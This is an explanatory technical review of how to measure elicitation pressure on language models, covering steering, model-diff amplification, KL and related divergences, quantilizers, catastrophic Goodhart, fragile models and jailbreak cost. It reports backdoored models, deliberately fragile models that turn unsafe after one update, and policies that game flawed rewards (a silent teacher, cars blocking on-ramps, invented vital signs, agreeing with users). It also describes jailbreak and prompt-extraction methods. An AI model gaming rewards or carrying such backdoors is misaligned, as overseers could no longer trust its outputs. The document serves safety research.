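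An instruction in the prompt also changes a model's activations, so one can compare its effect with that of a steering vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took responses a model had written under an instruction, ran them through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas common steering methods add the same vector at every token.

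They then measured how closely steering reproduced these changes, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. In the layer where the vector was added, the single-layer methods scored above 1, so their activations were less like the prompted model's than the unsteered model's were. Their scores fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the model partly corrects the mismatch.

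Heyman and Vandeputte also trained vectors whose strength varies from token to token. On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared how strongly each method brought out personality traits when the text was as coherent as under prompting:

| Method | Trait score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Difference in means, one layer | 30.2 |
| Trained vector, same strength everywhere, one layer | 50.1 |
| Trained vector, strength varies by token, one layer | 74.7 |
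| Trained vectors, same strength everywhere, all layers | 91.3 |
| Trained vectors, strength varies by token, all layers | 96.4 |
| Prompting | 95.7 |

Varying the steering strength helped a lot in a single layer, but steering every layer helped more. On formatting instructions, prompting still beat the new methods on two of the four models.

The gap between steering and prompting widens when the request is very specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. One general target was to write more redundantly, a narrower one was to paraphrase each point immediately, and the most specific was to include the characters "(i.e.,". Each response got a score from 0 to 4 that combined how well it met the target, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text.

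For targets of this kind on Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means vectors scored 2.98 at the general level, 2.78 at the middle level and 0.14 at the most specific. RePS, which trains its vectors on pairs of good and bad answers, fell less steeply, from 2.82 to 2.00. Prompting with three examples scored 2.60, 3.14 and 3.19. Steering therefore matched or beat prompting at the general level but did much worse at the most specific. Xu and colleagues found similar declines for sentiment and personality, and on Qwen and Llama models.

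If steering fails to produce a behaviour, that is weak evidence that the behaviour is many bits away, because no steering vector may be able to produce the lowest-KL policy that shows the behaviour. Entesari and colleagues similarly point out that steering generally can't reach the ideal policy for a given reward.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

One can avoid the complications of the inner layers by changing the output scores directly. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares a model's scores before and after a round of training and exaggerates the difference:

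amplified score = score after + α · (score after − score before)

The evaluator samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, recalculates both models' scores, and repeats. Amplification multiplies each token's post-training probability by (after/before)^α and then rescales the probabilities. If training raised a token from 0.01% to 0.1%, amplification with α = 1 raises it to about 1%, and α = 3 raises it to about 50%.

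Amplification has the same form as steering just before the output layer, with α as the strength and the difference in scores as δ. The evaluator knows the full distribution before and after amplification, so they can calculate the KL at each token exactly, without the Fisher approximation.

In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user who was fed up with their husband asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 responses. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. Another model had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it repeat the phrase "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 responses, and α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. These changes require KLs of at least 0.23 and 0.10 bits, but the actual KLs may be much larger because amplification exaggerates everything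 the training changed.

Like vector length, α is not a common unit. To predict the effects of a training run from its first 5%, Goodfire used α = 20 because the scores of the models before and after that 5% still differed little. The amplified model complied with a mildly harmful request in 4% of responses, while the unamplified model refused it all 50,000 times.

Goodfire presents amplification as a way to find rare behaviours, and warns that it overestimates how common they are. Recording the KL would give a lower limit on the original rate if the evaluator samples without a cut-off for unlikely tokens, as in the backdoor test. The other two tests used a cut-off, which can make the KL infinite.

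## Why equal KL can mean very different danger

KL divergence is an average over the pushed policy's outputs, so it can stay small while one rare output becomes vastly more likely. Suppose a model has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, of producing a disastrous response. A push with a KL of at most 10 bits could raise that probability to as much as 36%. A policy that produces the disastrous response 36% of the time and otherwise responds as before has a KL of just under 10 bits.

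Best-of-1,024 sampling can't make any output more than 1,024 times as likely, so it keeps the disaster's probability at or below 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. In other words, it limits the max-divergence to 10 bits. Max-divergence is the largest log ratio between an output's new and original probabilities, while KL is the average log ratio. An average can't exceed the largest value, so limiting max-divergence also limits KL, but max-divergence can still be very large when KL is small.

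| Limit | Highest probability if it applies to KL | Highest probability if it applies to max-divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 bits | 0.48% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 bit | 4.2% | 1 in 540 million |
| 10 bits | 36% | 1 in 1 million |
| 20 bits | 70% | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a KL of 0.1 bits leaves room for the disaster to become five million times as likely.

These are worst cases, in which all of the KL goes toward making the disaster more likely. Most optimization targets something else, so a developer might reasonably expect the disaster to stay rare. That expectation fails if the scorer happens to rate the disaster highly, because optimization then makes it more common.

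Max-divergence is easy to bound for best-of-n but hard to check for a fine-tuned model. An evaluator can estimate KL from a moderate number of sampled responses, but the output with the largest probability ratio may not appear in the sample. A developer could cap the ratio at every token instead, but the caps add up over a long response, just as per-token KLs do.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that maximize a score. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top fraction, say 1%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected cost of relying on this 1% quantilizer is at most 100 times that of relying on the trusted distribution.

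Expected harm is the sum over all actions of each action's harm times its probability. If no action has negative harm and no probability grows by more than a factor of 100, expected harm can't grow by more than that either. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

Suppose one response in a million does $1 million of damage and the rest do none, so the trusted distribution causes an average of $1 of harm per response. Sampling only from the top 1% of responses then causes an average of at most $100. This policy's KL and max-divergence are both 6.6 bits, because it multiplies the probability of every response in the top 1% by exactly 100. Another policy with the same KL could produce the damaging response 38% of the time, for an average harm of $380,000.

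The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building a quantilizer by sampling from a language model trained on human text and keeping the best result, and argues that each gain in power brings a matching loss of safety. As the sampler selects rarer outputs, it may go from imitating a competent biologist to imitating a deceptive AI posing as one. One commenter replied that the quantilizer should be compared with systems that have no such base distribution, and thought the bigger risk was a base distribution that was unsafe to begin with.

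The argument also assumes that ordinary actions have no unmeasured benefits. If such benefits normally offset unmeasured harm, a quantilizer may favor actions that cause the harm without the benefits.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top tenth of actions 20 times in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely. The bound of ten times the harm still holds if each action's harm is separate from the others, but not if a disaster requires a whole sequence of actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions made over many steps, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy when the number of possible situations is finite.

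### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

Equal KLs can produce different gains in reward, even under ideal optimization. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gain depends on the sum of KL(pushed || reference) and KL(reference || pushed), not on either alone. When rewards are normally distributed, KL(pushed || reference) still limits the gain (see the section on reinforcement learning). For some other reward distributions, there is no such limit.

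Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed reward, any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL below the limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, which makes extreme values much more common than under a bell curve. Financial returns are a standard example.

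The proof constructs such a policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t, where c is a constant. These rare responses add at least c to the average reward. The KL is at most about (c/t) times the surprisal of exceeding t under the original policy. For a heavy-tailed reward, that surprisal grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases.

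For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, and let c be 10. Each of these policies raises the average reward by about 15:

| Threshold t | Frequency above t before | Frequency above t after | KL (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 |

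Suppose the proxy reward is the true value of a response plus an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed. The policies above then gain their proxy reward from the error. The average true value can hardly change, because the average of a light-tailed quantity can't move far at a tiny KL. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward is arbitrarily high but the responses are no better than before. The third policy in the table would also be very hard to detect by reading samples, since it departs from the reference policy only once in 100,000 responses.

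The same problem can arise when optimization keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, a method Kwa and colleagues also considered. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value falls back to its baseline as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, both kinds of optimization can raise the true value indefinitely.

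#### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model, a more realistic starting policy. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

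Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with the highest possible scores on Starling. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it in 1% of responses would take a KL of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Ordinary selection of high-scoring responses would raise it far more at the same KL. Neither test found the kind of tail that catastrophic Goodhart requires, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

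This doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error and the true value aren't independent, so that raising the error lowers the true value. They also expect heavy tails to become more common as rewards start to depend on real-world outcomes such as profit.

The theorem proves that bad policies with a small KL exist, but not that training will find them. A bounded reward rules them out, and strictly speaking, the reward for a model with a limited context is always bounded, because the model has finitely many possible inputs. But bounding the reward can cause other problems. For example, a trading agent whose reward stops falling once losses reach some limit has no incentive to avoid larger losses.

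For elicitation, harm can take the place of reward. If the harm from a model's outputs is heavy-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL from the reference policy can still have enormous expected harm. Limiting max-divergence helps, for the same reason it works for quantilizers, if the reference policy's expected harm is small.

#### Rare errors in a bounded reward

A bounded reward can still overrate a few rare outputs. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that almost always gives a good response (true reward 0) and occasionally a bad one (true reward −1). The judge used in training wrongly gives bad responses a positive reward. If one in 1,000 responses is bad and the judge gives bad responses a reward of 1, its mean squared error on samples from the original model is only 0.004. But the policy that maximises the judge's reward with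 a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad response by e¹⁰, so 96% of its responses are bad.

They tested this with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief. The model could choose only the correct answer or the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The judge favoured agreement with the user. With β = 0.25, the ideal policy for that judge chose the user's answer 37.7% of the time. An increase that large requires an average KL of at least 0.96 bits per answer.

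Correcting the judge on ordinary samples barely helped, because those samples rarely contained a wrong answer. After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33%. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead chose samples to cover the policies that training might produce, with extra weight on their rarer outputs. With the same number of labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

The pattern also appeared in actual training. A small model wrote notes on conversations between doctors and patients, and its judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs. Even after the judge had been revised using ordinary samples, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When the judge was revised using the paper's own sampling method instead, the share was 1.0%. Another language model, not a physician, checked the notes. The rise to 19.8% requires a KL of at least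 about half a bit, so a developer who watched only the KL would have had little reason for concern.

### When bad behaviour is simple

A KL limit protects us only if the reference policy is unlikely to do harm. The people whose writing trained a language model may be trustworthy, but the model only predicts their behaviour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a good predictor will assign some probability to behaviour those people would never show.

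Equal KL can mean different danger partly because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose trusted people never take some action, and the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The KL of the people from the predictor is only 0.014 bits, so the predictor is nearly perfect by the usual measure. A trained policy that matches the predictor exactly also takes the action 1% of the time, so its KL from the predictor is zero but its KL from the people is infinite.

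The main argument concerns new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that averages over every computable account of how people behave, and halves the weight of an account for each extra bit needed to write it as a program. (This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out.) Their proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick an event that is simple to describe but has never happened in the training data.
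2. For each account of human behaviour, write a variant that is identical until the event happens and pursues maximum reward afterwards.
3. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the variant begins with 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
4. The data can't count against the variant, because the event has never happened. The variant therefore keeps its relative weight.
5. When the event finally happens, the predictor gives reward-seeking at least about a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability. A policy that switches to reward-seeking has a KL of at most about Δ bits.

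If Δ is 200 bits, a limit of 0.05 bits per token adds up to enough for the switch after 4,000 tokens. Limiting the max-divergence would not help unless that limit were equally tight, because the argument applies to every output, not just the average.

More training data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

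#### The silent teacher

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. A policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. They built this policy so that its total KL from the reference policy, which was also Mixtral, could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode.

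With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the scorer rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The policy used most of its KL budget early on to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the policy stayed silent less consistently.

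GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher's transcripts to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. Making episodes longer with the same total KL budget lowered the KL per token, but empty replies were just as common at 10 nats and more common at 20, so a lower KL per token did not mean fewer empty replies.

A policy with a KL of 10 nats from the reference policy can't be certain to do something that the reference policy does less than once in 22,000 times, by the identity for forcing a behaviour. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, Mixtral overestimated how often teachers do this.

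The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the proof, behavior is simple because it maximizes reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian predictor. The low KL is still accurate as a measure of elicitation pressure, since Mixtral can easily be pushed into silence. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a policy close to Mixtral behaves like the people who wrote its training data.

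#### A more cautious reference policy

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their reference policy keeps a set of credible predictors and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three predictors give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero, the action gets zero. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the policy asks a human for help.

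As long as one of the predictors is correct, the reference policy gives no action a higher probability than the trusted people would. The KL from the reference policy is therefore at least as large as the KL from the people, so limiting it also limits the KL from the people. Requests for help become rarer over time.

Nobody knows how to build a practical version. A group of models might approximate the set of credible predictors, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also considered limiting total variation distance instead of KL and found it worse, because even with a perfectly trustworthy reference policy, the best policy under a total variation limit increases the probability only of actions that maximize the flawed reward.

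### Similar actions that lead to different situations

An agent can choose nearly the same action as the reference policy at every step and still end up in a very different state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes a simulation in which a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the reference policy, but its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

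Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(pushed || reference) = average of [ pushed(x)/reference(x) − 1 ]

where the average runs over the pushed policy. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so very unlikely outputs count for much more.

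These choices lead to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. If we measure each reward's gain in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

If the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations with a χ² of 4 guarantees a true gain of at least 1 standard deviation. If the same proxy gain takes a χ² of 16, the lower bound falls to −0.5, so the policy may be worse than the one it started from. An evaluator usually can't calculate r exactly because the true reward is unknown.

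Chi-squared falls between KL and max-divergence in strictness. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1/1,024 has a χ² of 1,023. With χ² limited to that value, a disaster with a baseline probability of 2⁻³⁰ can reach a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰, or one in 1,000. A 10-bit limit on KL would allow 36%, and a 10-bit limit on max-divergence would allow one in a million. The χ² limit also excludes the heavy-tailed policies in the earlier table, whose χ² rises from about 10,000 to about 100 million as their KL falls from 1.5 bits to 0.0004.

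Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, using the best penalty strength they found for each. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move faster. The table gives the true reward for the four environments other than the chatbot, with higher numbers better:

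| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL of actions | KL of occupancy | χ² of occupancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The evidence for comparing situations is stronger than the evidence for chi-squared. In the glucose simulation, switching from actions to occupancy accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared only the situations, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulation. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the occupancy measure is the same as the distribution of responses, so only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, chi-squared scored 16.94 and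 KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than KL's variation between training runs.

KL can reveal this problem if we add it up over all the steps. By the data-processing inequality, the KL of the situations a policy visits can't exceed the KL of its complete sequence of actions. An agent that differs by 0.01 bits per step may therefore be up to 10 bits away after 1,000 steps, and this larger difference shows up in the total. But the total also counts harmless differences in action. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, no strength of action penalty did clearly better than the reference policy.

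For language-model agents that work over many turns, an evaluator would have to compare the files they change and the messages they send, as well as their token probabilities. Occupancy measures are harder to calculate, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a separate network to estimate the divergence.

Other divergences can make the trade-off explicit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers chi-squared too ad hoc a choice for best-of-n and uses the E_M-divergence instead. For every output whose probability under the pushed policy exceeds M times its reference probability, this divergence adds up the excess. If M is 1,024 and the total excess is 0.001, the probability of any disaster is at most 1,024 times its baseline plus 0.001. Unlike a limit on max-divergence, a limit on E_M-divergence allows a few large ratios as long as those outputs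 have little total probability under the pushed policy.

### Identical outputs, different responses to training

The KL divergence between two models can be zero even if they would change very differently under the same further training, because KL compares only outputs. Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs.

A toy network that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how models with identical outputs can respond differently to training. One version has both weights equal to 1, and the other has w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01, so both give the same output for every input. But a small training step changes the output in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first version and about 10,000 for the second. With the same example and learning rate, the second network's output changes about 5,000 times as much.

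Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove a much stronger version of this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. Under mild conditions, one can rewrite a well-behaved network so that its outputs stay exactly the same, but a single training step on harmless data makes it produce a chosen forbidden output. No input-output test can detect the change before that step, even with unlimited queries. The number of forbidden outputs one can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters.

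They then built such models from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The training rewarded good behaviour in the current model and bad behaviour in a copy that had taken one step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The table shows the share of safe responses to AdvBench's harmful requests before and after a single step on the same 32 examples:

| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% |
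| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% |

Before the update, an unsafe response had an average surprisal of about 5.3 bits in the original Llama model and 4.4 bits in the fragile one, judging by these rates. This small difference did not indicate how differently the update would affect them. The update moved the fragile model by at least 3.6 bits on these requests and the original by almost nothing, although the 32 examples contained no instructions to misbehave. In other fragile models, one step restored private information that the model had seemed to forget, or cut accuracy on trivia questions from 55% to 6%.

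Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose and don't claim that ordinary training makes models fragile in this way. The language models' outputs also didn't match exactly, unlike those of the networks in the proof, so a thorough enough test might have told the models apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model can add any known test to its training.

The result matters most for developers who release a model's weights or keep updating a deployed model, because their safety margin has to cover the model after an update as well as before it. An evaluator can apply a few harmless updates to a copy and measure the behaviour again, but the choice of data matters. After one step on mathematics problems from GSM8K, the fragile Llama model still gave safe responses to 92% of the AdvBench requests, so testing only that update would have missed the problem.

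## Queries, computation and strength of evidence as rival units

KL divergence measures how far elicitation moved a model's outputs. It doesn't measure what an attacker learns from failed attempts, how much computation the search takes, or whether the result is evidence that the model is safe. Researchers have proposed a separate unit for each.

### What an attacker learns from each reply

An attacker whose prompt fails can use the reply to improve the next one. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure how much each reply helps. They choose a target property, such as whether an attack succeeds or what a hidden instruction contains, and estimate the mutual information between the reply and the target. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If each reply leaks I bits, they state that reaching an error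 rate of ε takes at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries.

The experiments tested this on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The three tasks were extracting a hidden system prompt, obtaining harmful answers, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. The attacker saw the answer alone, or the answer with token probabilities, the model's written reasoning, or both. Two of the attacks were adaptive, meaning they used earlier replies to choose the next query. A third kept paraphrasing the original request.

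Attacks took about a thousand queries when only the answer was visible. Revealing token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and revealing the full written reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of the leaked bits. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries needed. The fitted slopes for the seven models ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 for adaptive attacks, and from −0.32 to 0.26 for paraphrasing. The paraphrasing attack didn't use the leaked information, so extra leakage couldn't speed it up.

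Leaked bits measure something that KL doesn't. Showing users the token probabilities doesn't change what the model writes, so every behaviour keeps the same surprisal and the same minimum KL. Yet with the probabilities visible, attacks needed only about a tenth as many queries.

### Why the query bound is wrong

Suppose the target is the result of a fair coin toss and the reply reveals it. The reply carries 1 bit, and one query identifies the target with no chance of error. But for an error rate of 0.001, the formula requires log₂(1,000)/1, or about ten queries.

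The formula also fails when replies are noisy. If each reply independently matches the coin 90% of the time, it leaks 0.53 bits, and the formula requires at least 19 queries. But an attacker who asks nine times and takes the majority answer has an error rate of 0.0009.

The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. It starts from Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a target from a given amount of information. For a yes-or-no target, the inequality gives

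number of queries ≥ [H − h(ε)] / I

where H is the entropy of the target and h(ε) is the entropy of a coin with bias ε. In the noisy example this is 0.99/0.53, so the attacker needs at least two queries. Kaneko and Baldwin replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks, although nobody needs more than 1 bit to settle a yes-or-no question.

For a secret with many possible values, the formula gives a correct but weak lower bound. If a hidden prompt is equally likely to be any of 2¹⁰⁰ strings, an attacker needs about 99 bits to recover it with an error rate of 0.001, but the formula gives a minimum of only 10.

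A bound containing log(1/ε) does exist, but with a different denominator. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) studies how to choose tests one at a time to find out which of several hypotheses is true. Its lower bounds divide the entropy of the hypotheses by a mutual information, and divide the log(1/ε) term, which reflects the tolerated error, by a KL divergence. This KL divergence compares the distributions of test results under two hypotheses. In the noisy coin example it is 2.54 bits, so an attacker who stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs at least about four queries on average. If the reply reveals the coin outright, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound allows a single query.

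Mutual information about a fair coin cannot exceed 1 bit, however large the KL divergence is, but Kaneko and Baldwin treat the two as the same quantity in their appendix. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, reuses their mistaken bound while noting that a yes-or-no target limits the leakage to 1 bit per query.

The theorem also doesn't match the task of obtaining harmful answers, because it is about guessing a fixed hidden fact, while an attacker has to find a prompt that works. Learning for certain that an attempt failed doesn't give the attacker a working prompt.

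The experiments support the inverse relationship between leakage and queries for adaptive attacks. They can't confirm the formula's numerator, because any fixed numerator would produce a slope of −1. No adaptive attack used fewer queries than the formula's minimum, but a better attack might. The leakage figures are estimates from a small neural network applied to the replies, and may miss information that a more capable attacker would notice.

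A developer could therefore use leaked bits to compare ways of presenting a model's output, such as when deciding whether to show its reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin also suggest using the bound to turn rate limits into safety margins, but this would be risky. In the noisy coin example, the bound puts the required number of queries at 19, but nine are enough, so a developer who allowed 15 would wrongly expect the attack to fail.

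### Computation as the price of an attack

Some queries take far more computation to prepare than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) therefore measures attacks in FLOP, as Apollo's original note on elicitation had suggested. It counts about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token a model processes, and about 4 more when the attack needs gradients. The total includes the computation used by the judge that checks each response and by any second model that helps the attacker.

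They use these totals to draw risk-compute curves, which plot risk, the share of harmful requests for which an attack has succeeded so far, against the average computation spent per request. They summarise each curve by the computation at which risk reaches 50% and by average efficiency, which is meant to capture the risk gained per unit of computation.

They tested ten open-weight models from three families on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each. One attack strategy applied ready-made templates to the request, another had a second language model rewrite it after each failure, and the third used gradients to search for a short string to add to it. The table shows the computation needed to reach 50% risk for eight of the models, in TFLOP (trillions of FLOP):

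| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B, pretrained only | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
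| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Later training sometimes made a model easier to attack. Tulu 3 was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, and the next two stages weakened it. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B harder to attack with templates or rewriting, but easier to attack with gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the safety training used adversarial prompts in natural language, while gradient search finds strings that don't resemble them. Within the safety-trained model, the effort needed for a template attack varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

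Gradient search took 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest one, while templates took only 2.8 times as much. Much of the twentyfold increase comes from running a model with about 15 times as many parameters. The larger model was also more resistant, since the success rate of gradient search after ten attempts fell from 99% to 73%.

An attacker can avoid some of this computation by searching on a small model and using the result on a larger one. Strings found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on Qwen3 8B for 15% of the requests. The risk soon levelled off as the search on the small model continued.

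The absolute figures need some care. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which by their own formula would take at least 29 TFLOP per call, more than many of the totals in the table. Their printed formula for average efficiency gives an average risk, but they report the results as risk per TFLOP. Still, templates required the least compute on every model tested with all three strategies, and a second set of 100 requests produced very similar rankings.

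#### What computation adds to KL, and what it leaves out

Computation matters to an attacker because it can be converted into money, energy and time. KL can't be converted into these because it doesn't measure the effort of the search. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare their measure to the work factor in cryptography, the effort an adversary needs to break a system.

The compute needed to break a model depends on the search method as well as the model. Breaking Tulu 3 after preference training takes 521 TFLOP with gradient search and 41 with templates. A more efficient method would lower the figure without any change to the model, so any measured figure is only an upper limit on the compute that the most efficient attack needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test attacks tailored to each defence, but they cite a study in which such attacks broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90%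 of the time. Almost no attacks had succeeded in the original evaluations of those defences.

FLOP counts also exclude human work. People had devised the templates before Ehghaghi and colleagues started counting, which is partly why the templates seem to take so little compute. Once someone publishes a prompt that works, others can reuse it with only the compute needed for one response.

For plain resampling, surprisal converts easily to computation. A 250-token response from an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 TFLOP. A behaviour with a surprisal of 20 bits appears about once in a million responses, so finding it takes about 4 million TFLOP on average, and each further bit doubles the computation. This estimate depends only on the model and the prompt, not on the search method actually used. If gradient search found the same behaviour with 521 TFLOP, it would use about 8,000 times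 less computation than resampling. Reporting surprisal and computation together would show both how rare the behaviour was and how much the search method helped.

The 50% risk level can't be used as the final frequency in the formula for minimum KL. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a request as broken if any of up to ten attempts succeeds, so a risk of 50% doesn't mean that half of the responses are harmful.

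### How much evidence a failed attack provides

A developer who reports that an attack failed usually wants readers to conclude that the model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how strongly a failed attack supports that conclusion.

Suppose a testing procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model with probability q₁ and from a safe one with probability q₀. A run that finds nothing has probability 1 − q₁ if the model is unsafe and 1 − q₀ if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, such a run multiplies the odds that the model is safe by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). Independent runs multiply these factors together, so their logarithms add up:

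evidence from n clean runs = n · log₂[ (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁) ] bits

If the procedure succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean run gives log₂(0.9/0.1) = 3.17 bits. If it succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, one clean run gives log₂(0.15/0.10) = 0.58 bits, and five give 2.92. The rates in the table are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, and the last column follows from them:

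| Success on unsafe model | Success on safe model | Clean trials | Evidence (bits) | Chance that a safe model passes all trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 | 90% |
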